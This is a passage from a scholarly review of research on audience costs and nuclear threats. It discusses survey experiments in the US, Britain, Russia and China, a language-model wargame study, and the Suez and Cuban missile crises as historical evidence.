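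These *p*-values do not give the size of the effects, but we can estimate it roughly. If the 476 respondents were split evenly into three groups, and their answers varied about as much as those of the Americans in the 2023 replication, the explicit and ambiguous groups must have differed by at least about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. That is a substantial penalty for a president who attacked North Korea, since Americans in the replication took a similar amount, 0.64 points, off a leader who threatened an ordinary war and did nothing.

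By the same calculation, groups this small gave the researchers about an 85% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.64 points, but only about a one in three chance of detecting one half that size. They can reasonably rule out a large penalty for abandoning an ambiguous threat, but a small one may exist.

### Whether respondents noticed the hint

Respondents may not have penalized a conventional response after the ambiguous post because they didn't read the post as a nuclear threat and so saw nothing inconsistent. To check, Smetana and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they showed people either the ambiguous or the explicit threat and asked them to rate the likelihood of different American responses from 0 to 100. Respondents thought nuclear use slightly more likely after the explicit threat, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.497). The researchers concluded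 that Americans notice the nuclear hint but find it less binding.

The follow-up had only 151 respondents, too few to give much confidence in its results. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, a study of this size would miss a real difference of 10 points nearly half the time.

Taken at face value, though, the follow-up weakens the case for explicit threats. Americans who read a president's promise of nuclear retaliation thought retaliation hardly more likely than did those who read only a hint. They may have doubted that any president would carry out the threat. North Korean leaders might judge the president differently.

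### What the experiment leaves open

In this experiment, "backing down" meant ordering a conventional attack. The researchers chose this because Sagan and Martin were arguing about the choice between nuclear and conventional retaliation, and because they thought it unrealistic that a president would do nothing after the deaths of 650 American troops. The result favours Martin's side. Had Smith done nothing, respondents might have objected that he broke his promise of a devastating response, even though that promise was ambiguous. An ambiguous nuclear threat could therefore commit a president to war but not to the use of nuclear weapons.

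It is also unclear how much of the penalty after the explicit threat was for inconsistency. Respondents disliked nuclear strikes, so some may have rated Smith lower for threatening one, whatever happened next. Comparing the explicit threat with the other two messages cannot separate Kertzer and Brutger's two reasons for punishing a leader, inconsistency and belligerence. To the extent that respondents were punishing belligerence, the penalty gave Smith no reason to carry out the threat.

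Still, the results for the explicit threat count against part of Nomikos's argument. He expected voters not to punish a president for dropping a threat of war that they did not want carried out, giving American threats against North Korea as an example. Smetana and colleagues' respondents disliked nuclear use, yet they approved less of a president who explicitly threatened it and then held back. Nomikos could reply that his example involved no attack, while the attack in their scenario had killed more than 2,000 people.

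The choice of North Korea also matters because it has nuclear weapons, so respondents may have rejected a nuclear strike partly out of fear of retaliation. Americans might be more willing to see nuclear weapons used against a country without any, such as Iraq or Libya in the 1990s, which would weaken the political case for a conventional response.

Sagan was also concerned with foreign opinion, and Japan's government might react much less calmly than Americans did to a conventional response to the Okinawa attack. Smetana and colleagues acknowledge this and call for similar experiments on foreign audiences.

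They also suggest that Sagan's argument could still hold in full if leaders feel trapped because they wrongly believe the public will punish them for abandoning an ambiguous threat. Sagan's example of Kennedy and Cuba likewise rests on what a leader believed. Testing whether leaders hold this mistaken belief would require experiments on politicians and officials, which Smetana and colleagues recommend.

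### A threat that is free to abandon

Smetana and colleagues point out that if presidents can abandon an ambiguous threat without penalty, making one carries little risk for them, but the threat is also less believable. In the worked example from Fearon's theory, an ambiguous threat raised the share of leaders who would fight from 17% to 25%. If backing down carries no penalty, the share stays at 17%, and domestic politics gives the target no reason to take the threat into account.

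An ambiguous threat could still deter if the target doesn't know how forgiving American voters are, or expects the president to worry about allies.

The experiment gives explicit threats an advantage on this point, though perhaps a modest one. In an invented example that follows the pattern of the results, approval is 5 out of 7 for a conventional response without a threat, 4.2 for a conventional response after an explicit threat, and 3.5 for a nuclear strike. The explicit threat cuts the political advantage of the conventional response from 1.5 points to 0.7, which pushes the president towards nuclear use, but the conventional response is still more popular. A target that understood this would take the explicit threat somewhat more seriously than a hint, but would not think that public opinion forced the president to use nuclear weapons.

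This is a long way from lock-in. It is also reassuring about the commitment trap, if presidents judge public opinion correctly.

### Russia and China

Fearon expected audience costs to be highest in democracies, but the nuclear threats that have most worried Western governments in recent years came from Russia.

Smetana (2025), in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, ran an audience cost experiment on Russian citizens and found that they too disapproved of leaders who threatened military force and backed down. The effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the Russian leadership than among its supporters. This makes audience costs less effective at committing Vladimir Putin to his threats, because the people most ready to punish an empty threat already opposed him, and disapproval from his supporters would be more dangerous to him.

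The experiment concerned military force in general, so it does not show how Russians would react to an abandoned nuclear threat. The American results suggest that the threat's wording would matter, but Russians may not share Americans' dislike of nuclear use to the same degree.

In Russia, powerful groups inside the regime may be a more important audience than ordinary citizens. Troitskiy (2026), in *Offsetting Audience Costs*, argues that the Kremlin has bargained with these groups, before and during the war in Ukraine, to limit defections and settle who would answer for risky decisions. Troitskiy thinks this bargaining partly offsets the audience costs of the war going badly and has also shaped Russian talk of nuclear escalation. If so, Putin can arrange in advance to be forgiven, and a survey of the public would overstate how far his threats bind him.

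Researchers have also found audience costs in China. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe describe experiments that asked Chinese citizens about their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. Approval of the government rose when it made vague threats and did not act on them.

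The pattern in China resembles the one that Smetana and colleagues found in the United States, although the political systems are very different. The Chinese experiments also did not involve nuclear threats, and leaders who backed down in them did nothing, rather than launching a conventional attack. Two sets of experiments are limited evidence, but in both the public held leaders to explicit threats more than to vague ones. The Chinese result also suggests that vague threats are even less informative to a target, because a government that gains support at home by making them has a reason to do so whether or not it intends to fight.

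## Experiments on the people who are threatened

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that Americans punish a president for backing down from an explicit nuclear threat, but not from an ambiguous one. This is only indirect evidence that explicit threats work better, because an audience cost makes a threat more credible only if the target knows about it. To get direct evidence, researchers have to ask people in the threatened country whether they believe the threat and would give in to it.

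Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, took a first step by surveying two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs) about Russian threats. *Delegating Destruction*, their published article on the same surveys, focuses on nuclear weapons that a computer can launch. It compares ambiguous and explicit threats only in an appendix, though Schwartz and Horowitz still say there is strong evidence that explicit threats do better.

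The researchers expected explicit threats to be more credible because of the lock-in and selection effects in Fearon's theory. They also expected explicit threats to alarm the target into arming itself.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain has promised to help defend as a fellow member of NATO. Respondents also learned that the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 and that Russia still had a large stockpile of nuclear weapons.

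All respondents first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin publicly warned NATO not to launch missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or use strike aircraft against them. The text added that Russian radar and satellites could detect either one. After answering some questions, respondents read a second version of the story, in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries immediately at the first sign that NATO had used missiles or strike aircraft. In the public surveys, a random half of the respondents read that a computer would control the launch, while for the rest, humans would make the decision.

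Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. They measured effectiveness by asking how strongly respondents would support or oppose Britain crossing it alongside its allies.

Sceptics of nuclear coercion would expect this threat to fail, because Russia is using it to protect a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sechser and Fuhrmann count that as a failure of nuclear blackmail. Respondents could doubt the threat because Putin has made nuclear threats over Ukraine that he did not carry out, or take it seriously because he has accepted enormous losses there.

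The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought there was a more than 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. Respondents also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not forbidden.

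The explicit threat changed people's beliefs more than their preferences. It raised the share of people who thought nuclear use was likely by 21 percentage points, but lowered the share willing to cross the red line by only 9. Many people apparently took the threat more seriously and still wanted to defend Estonia.

The 45% also appears to combine the two kinds of explicit threat. In the published article, support for crossing the red line was between 42% and 47% after an explicit threat, and lower when a computer controlled the launch. An ordinary explicit threat, which leaves the decision to the leader, therefore seems to have reduced support from 54% to about 47%.

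Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey in February 2024 with about 1,060 people and slightly different wording. Explicit threats were again more credible and more effective than the ambiguous one.

### Members of Parliament

In October 2024, 117 MPs took a shorter version of the survey. Labour MPs made up 67% of the sample, compared with 61% of the House of Commons. Each MP read the ambiguous threat first and then both explicit ones in random order.

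| | Ambiguous | Explicit | Explicit and automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Average opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Both explicit threats scored significantly higher than the ambiguous one for credibility and effectiveness, but the differences were small. The researchers also tested only whether the explicit threats scored higher, which is an easier test to pass than one for a difference in either direction. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, the average MP still leaned towards crossing the red line after every threat.

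The effect looks larger if one counts only whether MPs supported crossing the red line. Support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one, and about 9 points lower than after the ordinary explicit one. Naming nuclear weapons without automating the launch therefore seems to have lowered support by only about 4 points.

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about one in three even when Putin's warning did not mention nuclear weapons, and an explicit threat raised that estimate by only about four points. This fits Kissinger's and Bundy's view that a nuclear arsenal is frightening enough without an open threat. However, the survey had no version in which Putin stayed silent, so it cannot show whether his ambiguous warning added to the fear that Russia's arsenal would have caused anyway.

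The public gave explicit threats much more weight than the MPs did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better, though they concede that the average MP is far from an expert. A Russian leader would presumably care more about how MPs react, because they have more direct influence over whether Britain fights. But public fear could still help him, since a government can back down more easily when its voters want it to.

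### The backlash

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the British public see Russia as more threatening. They also made the public more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. The MPs did not answer these questions.

Such reactions would harm Russia slowly, because Britain would need years to turn higher spending into more weapons. The gain in credibility would be immediate, so Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader in a crisis might consider it worth the later harm. A government that expected to face the same opponent again might be less willing to accept that harm, because Britain could arm itself enough to make the next Russian invasion less likely to succeed, and would then have less reason to give way to a nuclear threat.

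### Differences besides the wording

The surveys were not a pure test of explicit against ambiguous wording, because several other things changed between the two versions of the story.

The ambiguous threat was unusually weak. In the Estonia scenario, Putin drew a clear red line but promised no punishment and did not hint that he might use nuclear weapons, though respondents knew Russia had them. Perry at least promised a devastating response. The 21-point difference in the first survey may therefore overstate what a leader would gain by naming nuclear weapons instead of hinting at them as Perry did. In the small follow-up by Smetana and colleagues, which used a hint modelled on Perry's, Americans thought nuclear use was hardly more likely after an explicit threat than after the hint.

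In the explicit threat, Putin also named Britain as a possible target of the nuclear weapon. Some British respondents may have turned against crossing the red line for that reason, and a threat to strike NATO forces inside Estonia might have frightened them less.

An even more important difference is that after the explicit threats, but not the ambiguous one, respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order to the Russian military. This evidence of preparations might have raised their estimates of the chance of nuclear use even if Putin had said nothing in public. Schwartz and Horowitz included the confirmation to compare strong versions of the automated and non-automated threats. That was sensible for their main question, but it makes the comparison with the ambiguous threat harder to interpret.

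Finally, the ambiguous threat always came first. Respondents who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers want, or react to the one thing that has changed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies in which telling people a study's purpose barely changed its results, and others in which asking the same people twice gave similar results to asking separate groups. They add that respondents who wanted to seem consistent would change their answers too little, which would hide part of the effect. These are reasonable defences of asking people twice, but they don't show that the order didn't affect the results, because nobody read an explicit threat first.

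The fixed order resembles one realistic situation, in which a leader hints first and becomes explicit when the hint fails. A leader who opened a crisis with an explicit threat might get a different reaction.

A better test would assign people to four groups. Two would read a hint like Perry's and two an explicit threat, and one group in each pair would also learn that intelligence agencies had confirmed a launch order. Suppose the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 35% after the hint alone, 50% after the hint with the order, 40% after the explicit threat alone and 55% after the explicit threat with the order. The order would then add 15 points and the explicit wording only 5, but someone who compared just the 35% and 55% groups would see a difference of 20.

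These problems affect both the public and the MPs. The MPs' estimates rose by only about four points, even though the explicit threat had a confirmed order behind it and named their own country as a target. Changing only the wording might have had hardly any effect on their estimates.

### Letting a computer decide

A leader who makes an explicit threat can still choose not to carry it out, but gives up that choice by handing the launch decision to a computer. Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, calls this perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. The computer will launch however bad the consequences are, unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

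The Soviet Perimeter system stopped short of this. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a bunker.

In the Estonia scenario, by contrast, Russian artificial intelligence would automatically launch a nuclear weapon in response to a conventional attack, and intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on. In the first survey, respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. With the computer in control, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% when Putin was. This comparison is more reliable than the one with the ambiguous threat, because respondents were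 randomly assigned to one of the two explicit threats and intelligence agencies had confirmed both.

Even so, respondents did not treat the launch as certain, although the text said that the computer would make the final decision. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Putin would launch if the choice was his should have raised that estimate to 100% if they were sure that the computer would fire. A rise of 12.3 points would mean that they expected the computer to fire in only about a quarter of the cases in which Putin would have held back.

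Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might allow a human to override it. The second public sample still found automated threats more credible, but the difference in effectiveness was no longer statistically significant. The MPs, who read the same revised wording, thought nuclear use about equally likely whether or not a computer controlled the launch, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when a computer did (*p* ≈ 0.02). Neither the advantage in credibility nor the advantage in effectiveness appeared in all three surveys.

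The MPs' answers are puzzling because a threat is supposed to become more effective by becoming more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology was unfamiliar, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat if the government could blame a new kind of machine. The surveys tested neither explanation. With so few MPs and several comparisons, the result could also be partly due to chance.

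Fear of an accident gives NATO a reason to respect the red line only if crossing it increases the risk of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help persuade a target to back down, but in the first survey automation did not raise the extra risk that members of the public saw in crossing the line. When a computer controlled the launch, they thought nuclear use after a crossing 12.3 percentage points more likely, and they thought accidental use over 13 points more likely even if NATO respected the line.

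The same subtraction gives a rough idea of how much danger the MPs associated with crossing the red line. After the ordinary explicit threat, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if NATO crossed it and the chance of an accident at 26.3% if NATO did not, so crossing it added about 12 percentage points. With a computer in control, it added about 11. Under the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, an extra risk of 12 percentage points deters NATO only if it values the missile and air strikes at less than about an eighth of the harm from a nuclear attack. If an MP used the full 38.5%, the strikes would have to be worth more than a third of that harm to justify crossing the line.

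On this calculation, automation should not have made the MPs more cautious, but it did. Perhaps they expected giving way to end the crisis and get the computer switched off. Or they may not have weighed the probabilities this way, which would support Perkovich's doubts about the formula.

A real leader would also have to convince the target that the automated system was on. No Western intelligence report supported Khrushchev's claim that his rockets would "fly automatically". Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could demonstrate the system or vouch for it in public and private statements. They also think a leader might deliberately leave it unclear whether the system was on, because even a modest chance that it was could frighten an opponent while causing less outrage than an open announcement. This would be another form of ambiguous threat, but their surveys did not test it.

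### Whether targets expect punishment for a bluff

Schwartz and Horowitz assume that explicit threats are more believable partly because the target expects a leader's own public to punish a bluff. They did not ask their British respondents whether the Russian public would do so. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans a similar question in October 2025, but about a threat of conventional military force.

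In their story, an unnamed Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. For some respondents, Country A's leader makes no threat. For others, the leader threatens to remove the base by force unless the United States withdraws it. In both cases the United States keeps the base and Country A does nothing. Respondents then said whether they thought the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

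Americans expected a foreign public's approval of its leader to be 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat. This contradicts Snyder and Borghard's suspicion that targets fail to recognise audience costs, at least when a researcher asks about them directly. A government in a real crisis may not consider the other side's voters.

Respondents expected about the same punishment whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. The empty threat lowered expected approval by 27.1 points in a democracy and 30.0 in a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.579). Before revealing how the crisis ended, Takei and colleagues also asked respondents how likely Country A was to attack if the United States kept the base. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship, again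 with no significant difference.

The Americans in this survey therefore gave democracies none of the advantage that Fearon expected. A threat's credibility depends on the punishment that the target expects the leader to face for bluffing, even if the target is wrong. If other targets think the same way as these Americans, Putin can gain as much credibility from a public threat as a democratic leader can, even though the Russians most willing to punish him for an empty threat already oppose him.

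Americans may overestimate how much approval a foreign leader would lose by breaking a threat. In this survey they predicted a loss of 28.6 points, whereas Tomz found that an American president lost about 16. The scenarios and questions were different, so the gap is only suggestive. But if targets do overestimate the loss, leaders can make believable threats and still be freer to back down than their opponents realise.

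The survey does not show that expected punishment made the threat believable. A leader who plans to attack has more reason to issue an ultimatum than one who does not, so respondents may have taken the threat as evidence of the leader's plans. Takei and colleagues note that a public threat could also be credible because breaking it would damage the leader's reputation abroad.

The researchers did not separate punishment for breaking a threat from punishment for making one, because they wanted to know only whether targets notice audience costs of any kind. Only punishment for breaking the threat would pressure the leader to carry it out.

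The study also did not include an ambiguous threat. Americans and Chinese citizens both seem to forgive leaders who abandon vague threats, but Takei and colleagues did not test whether foreigners know this. If foreigners don't, they may expect a leader who has only hinted at force to feel bound to follow through. An ambiguous threat could then frighten the target nearly as much as an explicit one while leaving the leader free to drop it.

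### Whether costly signals get through

Theories of costly signalling assume that the target will recognise the cost and draw the right conclusion. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this for sunk costs. In three experiments, he randomly assigned high resolve to some participants, who were then more likely than others to sink costs. But the participants who received these signals did not back down as the senders had expected, so the senders followed the theory more closely than their targets did.

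In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) studied members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and members of the public. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved these people thought a state was. Because the Knesset members were politicians, their answers are better evidence than the public's of how governments read such signals.

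The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Quek looked at whether people gave way, while Yarhi-Milo and colleagues looked at what people believed about the sender's resolve. A target can conclude that an opponent is determined and still refuse its demand, as many of the British respondents did over Estonia.

The size of the cost may matter too. In Quek's later experiments, sunk costs, like tied hands, made a threat more credible only when they were large. But a target might still take an ambiguous threat seriously if it overestimated the threatener's penalty for dropping it.

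Yarhi-Milo and colleagues also found that how credible Knesset members thought a signal was depended on their foreign policy views, not on their military or political experience. The same threat could therefore seem serious to one prime minister and empty to the next. Schwartz and Horowitz found no consistent difference between hawks and doves in their samples of the public or among the MPs, though with only 117 MPs they could easily have missed a moderate one in that group.

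### Simulated crises with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them.

Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the 27% does not show how much difference the threats made. It also does not show whether explicit threats work better, because some of the conditional threats stated the trigger but not the punishment. One promised only "appropriate measures" in response to nuclear use. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through, which gave its opponents good reason to ignore them. The game also offered several concessions, but no model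 ever chose even the smallest. The low success rate may therefore reflect how these models behave more than how well nuclear threats work.

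## Three crises in the records: Suez, Cuba and Iraq

Surveys can show that people disapprove of an invented leader who drops a threat, but not whether a real leader feared that disapproval or a real opponent counted on it. Historians look for evidence of such fears and expectations in tapes, minutes, memoirs and old opinion polls, a method political scientists call process tracing. It is especially useful for establishing the order of events. If voters were already demanding tough action in August, a threat made in September did not create the demand.

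Each crisis happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have ended without the threat. Leaders also slant what they write for posterity, so a private remark on tape is better evidence than a memoir.

To look for audience costs in crises since 1945, Snyder and Borghard started with a published catalogue of international crises and picked out those in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They then studied the cases that should have been easiest for Fearon's theory to explain, either because the threat was a plain ultimatum or because leaders seemed to fear punishment at home for backing down. If audience costs had little effect even in these cases, they probably had less in others.

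The clearest proof would be a public that opposed military action before the leader threatened it, but then punished the leader for not following through. Snyder and Borghard found no clear-cut case of this. Their four main cases came out as follows.

| Crisis | What followed the threat | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France attacked briefly, then withdrew, and voters did not punish them | Most voters had not wanted to use force |
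| Sino-Indian border, 1962 | China stood firm, India persisted and they fought | Indian leaders and voters both thought China was the aggressor and expected to win |
| Cuba, 1962 | The Soviet Union removed its missiles | American opinion was already hawkish, and Khrushchev gave little thought to audience costs |
| Iran hostages, 1979–81 | Jimmy Carter did not follow through, and voters punished him | Voters had wanted a tougher policy before he made the threat |

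The Iranian case also suggests that what a leader demands can matter more than how plainly the leader words the threat. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran, Carter warned of "extremely grave" consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and sent an aircraft carrier. Iran toned down its rhetoric and did neither. In April 1980 he said more plainly that military action would be the only step left if sanctions failed to free the hostages. This time Iran had to give them up to comply, not just refrain from harming or trying them, and it kept them.

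Four cases are too few to establish how often audience costs matter. In addition, the United States took part in 54 of the crises that Snyder and Borghard surveyed, and a country that strong may not need audience costs for its threats to be believed.

### Britain's ultimatum to Egypt

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had held on a lease. Britain and France decided to take it back, and France secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt to give the two countries a pretext. Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then told the Israeli and Egyptian armies to withdraw ten miles from the canal within twelve hours, and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They said that if either side refused, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance".

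Britain and France threatened Egypt with conventional force, stating a demand, a deadline and a punishment, but Nasser defied them. They bombed Egyptian airfields, landed a small force at the northern end of the canal, and on 6 November accepted a cease-fire and began to withdraw, leaving Nasser in control.

The opinion polls that Snyder and Borghard collected show no sign that British voters turned against the prime minister, Anthony Eden, although Fearon's theory predicts that they would.

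| Date in 1956 | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum, backed by troops? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Was military action in Egypt right? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was military action in Egypt right? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was it right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% |

Four or five days after the cease-fire, 53% of people polled also said they agreed with Eden's handling of the crisis. The Guardian remarked that the government was getting credit for stopping a war. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament about the plot with Israel, but not for stopping the operation before it was complete. The Conservatives who complained about the withdrawal had wanted a hard line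 from the beginning.

Eden carried out part of his threat, which is one possible objection to Snyder and Borghard's reading of Suez. They reply that nobody in Britain argued that such a half-hearted operation had fulfilled it, and that in theory a failed show of force should make retreat more embarrassing. A better objection is that Eden had a good excuse, because the United States had forced him to stop. Snyder and Borghard themselves list his deference to President Eisenhower among the ways leaders save face. Suez may therefore be better evidence that voters accept a decent excuse, as later survey experiments also found, than that they never mind a broken threat.

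The ultimatum was also a poor example of tying hands, because Britain and France had already decided to attack and wanted Nasser to refuse. We can learn from it how voters treated a leader who did less than he had said he would, but little about whether an explicit threat can frighten an opponent who might otherwise have resisted.

Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser watched film of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square and then cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. This is some evidence that the British public's power over its government made the threat less believable, although such power is supposed to make a democracy's threats more believable. Kenneth Schultz's rival theory, that a democracy's threat is most credible when the opposition party supports it, fits this case better.

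### Soviet rockets and American money

The Suez crisis also produced one of the first Soviet nuclear threats against Western Europe. Egypt had appealed to Moscow for help, and on 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eden asking what position Britain would be in if a stronger state attacked it, perhaps with rockets. Snyder and Borghard describe the Soviet messages as threats of missile attacks on London, Paris and Tel Aviv. But Bulganin phrased his message to Eden as a question and did not say that the Soviet Union would fire rockets.

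Britain and France stopped fighting the next day. Someone who knew only the dates might conclude that the hint had worked.

But Eisenhower had also made a threat. He sent his treasury secretary, George Humphrey, to insist that Britain halt at once or the United States would block its access to dollars from the International Monetary Fund and to American export credit, at a time when the pound was already in trouble. Snyder and Borghard credit this threat with the cease-fire. It was specific and, unlike a rocket attack on London, could have been carried out within days at little risk to the country making it.

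France's behaviour supports the view that financial pressure can explain Britain's retreat without the Soviet Union's veiled nuclear threat. Paris was also a target of the threat, yet the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, was upset by Britain's decision and wanted to press on. He stopped because France couldn't continue alone. Bulganin's letter may have added to the alarm in London. The researchers' account contains no sign that it did, but they were studying threats by democracies and weren't looking for one.

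An American threat from the previous year was much more explicit. In 1954–55 Communist China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Eisenhower at first kept his public warnings vague to win over doves at home. When he wanted a stronger deterrent, he said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend the islands "just as you would use a bullet or anything else".

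The statement caused an outcry in the United States and abroad, and Eisenhower changed course. In March 1955 he told his security team that a war over the islands would be undesirable because the allies would not support it and Americans would be divided. He sent an admiral to suggest that the Nationalists withdraw from the islands. China eventually backed down, so the threat may have worked, but Snyder and Borghard cite no Chinese records that would show why. Because the protests were against the threat itself, they gave Eisenhower a reason to abandon it instead of locking him into it.

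### Kennedy's warnings about Cuba

In late summer 1962, the Republican senator Kenneth Keating was publicising rumours that Soviet missiles had arrived in Cuba. On 4 September President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive ground-to-ground missiles appeared there. On 13 September he told a press conference that if Cuba gained the ability to attack the United States, "the United States would act". He named the red line in both statements but did not specify the response.

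The warnings came after Moscow had decided to send the missiles and begun sending them. Sagan uses the case as his classic example of a believable threat that fails because the other side has already made its choice. A blunter warning in September would also have come too late.

On 16 October, after the missiles were discovered, Kennedy met the advisers who became known as ExComm, and a hidden recorder taped the discussion. Speaking of whether the United States would accept missiles in Cuba, he said, "Last month I said we weren't going to," and added that he should have said he didn't care. But having said it, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. Three days later General Maxwell Taylor argued that American strength anywhere in the world depended on the credibility of its responses. Kennedy agreed: "So that's why we've got to respond." His staff also drafted a speech, which he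 never gave, announcing an air attack on the missile sites. Part of the stated purpose was to show Moscow that the United States "means what it says".

In the speech he did give, on 22 October, Kennedy made two different threats. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and announced a naval blockade as a first step without saying what would follow. He also said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". He didn't use the word "nuclear" for the response, but his meaning was unmistakable.

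People who cite Cuba as a success for nuclear threats often treat the two threats as one. The ambiguous threat backed the demand to remove the missiles, but Kennedy also promised Khrushchev in return, publicly, that he would not invade Cuba and, secretly, that he would remove American missiles from Turkey. The explicit threat was meant to deter a missile launch, which never happened, and the American records can't show whether Khrushchev would ever have ordered one. Sagan thinks the threat may have made a deliberate launch less likely but also created a disturbing risk. If someone in Cuba had fired a missile by accident, or if a radar had falsely reported a launch, Kennedy would have been under more pressure to carry out the entire American nuclear war plan.

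### Whether his own words trapped him

Sagan considers Cuba the strongest example of a president who believed his earlier threats compelled him to take dangerous actions he would rather have avoided. He writes that a commitment trap brought on the most serious nuclear crisis of the Cold War.

Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy worried about failing to carry out a threat, but they think other pressures would have pushed him the same way. Even before the government revealed the missiles, 70% of Americans wanted tougher measures against Castro, though not war. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that the administration issued the warning of 4 September because domestic politics required it, not because it expected Soviet missiles, so on this account the public's mood produced the threat.

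The tapes support both readings. The day after his speech, Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed that he would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing, but neither mentioned the September warnings. In other discussions, they and their advisers worried that inaction would make them look scared of Cuba or let it blackmail its neighbours, and those fears also did not depend on anything Kennedy had said. But in his remark of 16 October, Kennedy compared his position with the one he would have been in had he kept quiet, which is the comparison that defines an audience cost.

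The disagreement is partly about whose opinion counts. Snyder and Borghard test Fearon's claim about voters, while Sagan's commitment trap includes a country's reputation abroad. When Kennedy said the risks would increase, he may well have been thinking of Moscow. Bundy was the only ExComm member to use the word "audience", once, on 27 October, and he was referring to the Soviets and the NATO allies. This fits Sagan's argument better than Fearon's.

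Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, noticed that the September statements required little. "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" he asked on 16 October. He suggested that close surveillance, a blockade and a sharper warning might be enough. (Two published transcripts of the tape give his previous sentence differently.) Kennedy chose a blockade over an air attack, and he traded away the missiles in Turkey.

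The record therefore supports a modest version of Sagan's claim. The September warnings probably added to pressure that would have forced some American response anyway. They did not determine what that response would be, and none of the taped remarks that Sagan or Snyder and Borghard quote suggests that the warnings made a nuclear strike more likely. This supports Susan Martin's point that a vague threat can commit a leader to act without committing the leader to a particular weapon.

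### What Khrushchev made of them

The historian Marc Trachtenberg tested the theory of audience costs in a 2012 study of great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he held that the theory works only if the opponent realises that these costs make it hard for a democracy's leaders to back down. In a rebuttal, Slantchev summarises Trachtenberg as arguing that opponents ignore such commitments and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

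Khrushchev seems to fail the test. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him before the September warnings that missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion in the U.S.", but he went ahead. He considered American politics, but expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections, by which time they would be ready to fire. According to an aide, it never occurred to anyone in Moscow that publicising a trade for the Turkish missiles would make things harder for the White House. Snyder and Borghard conclude that audience costs did not make Khrushchev withdraw the missiles.

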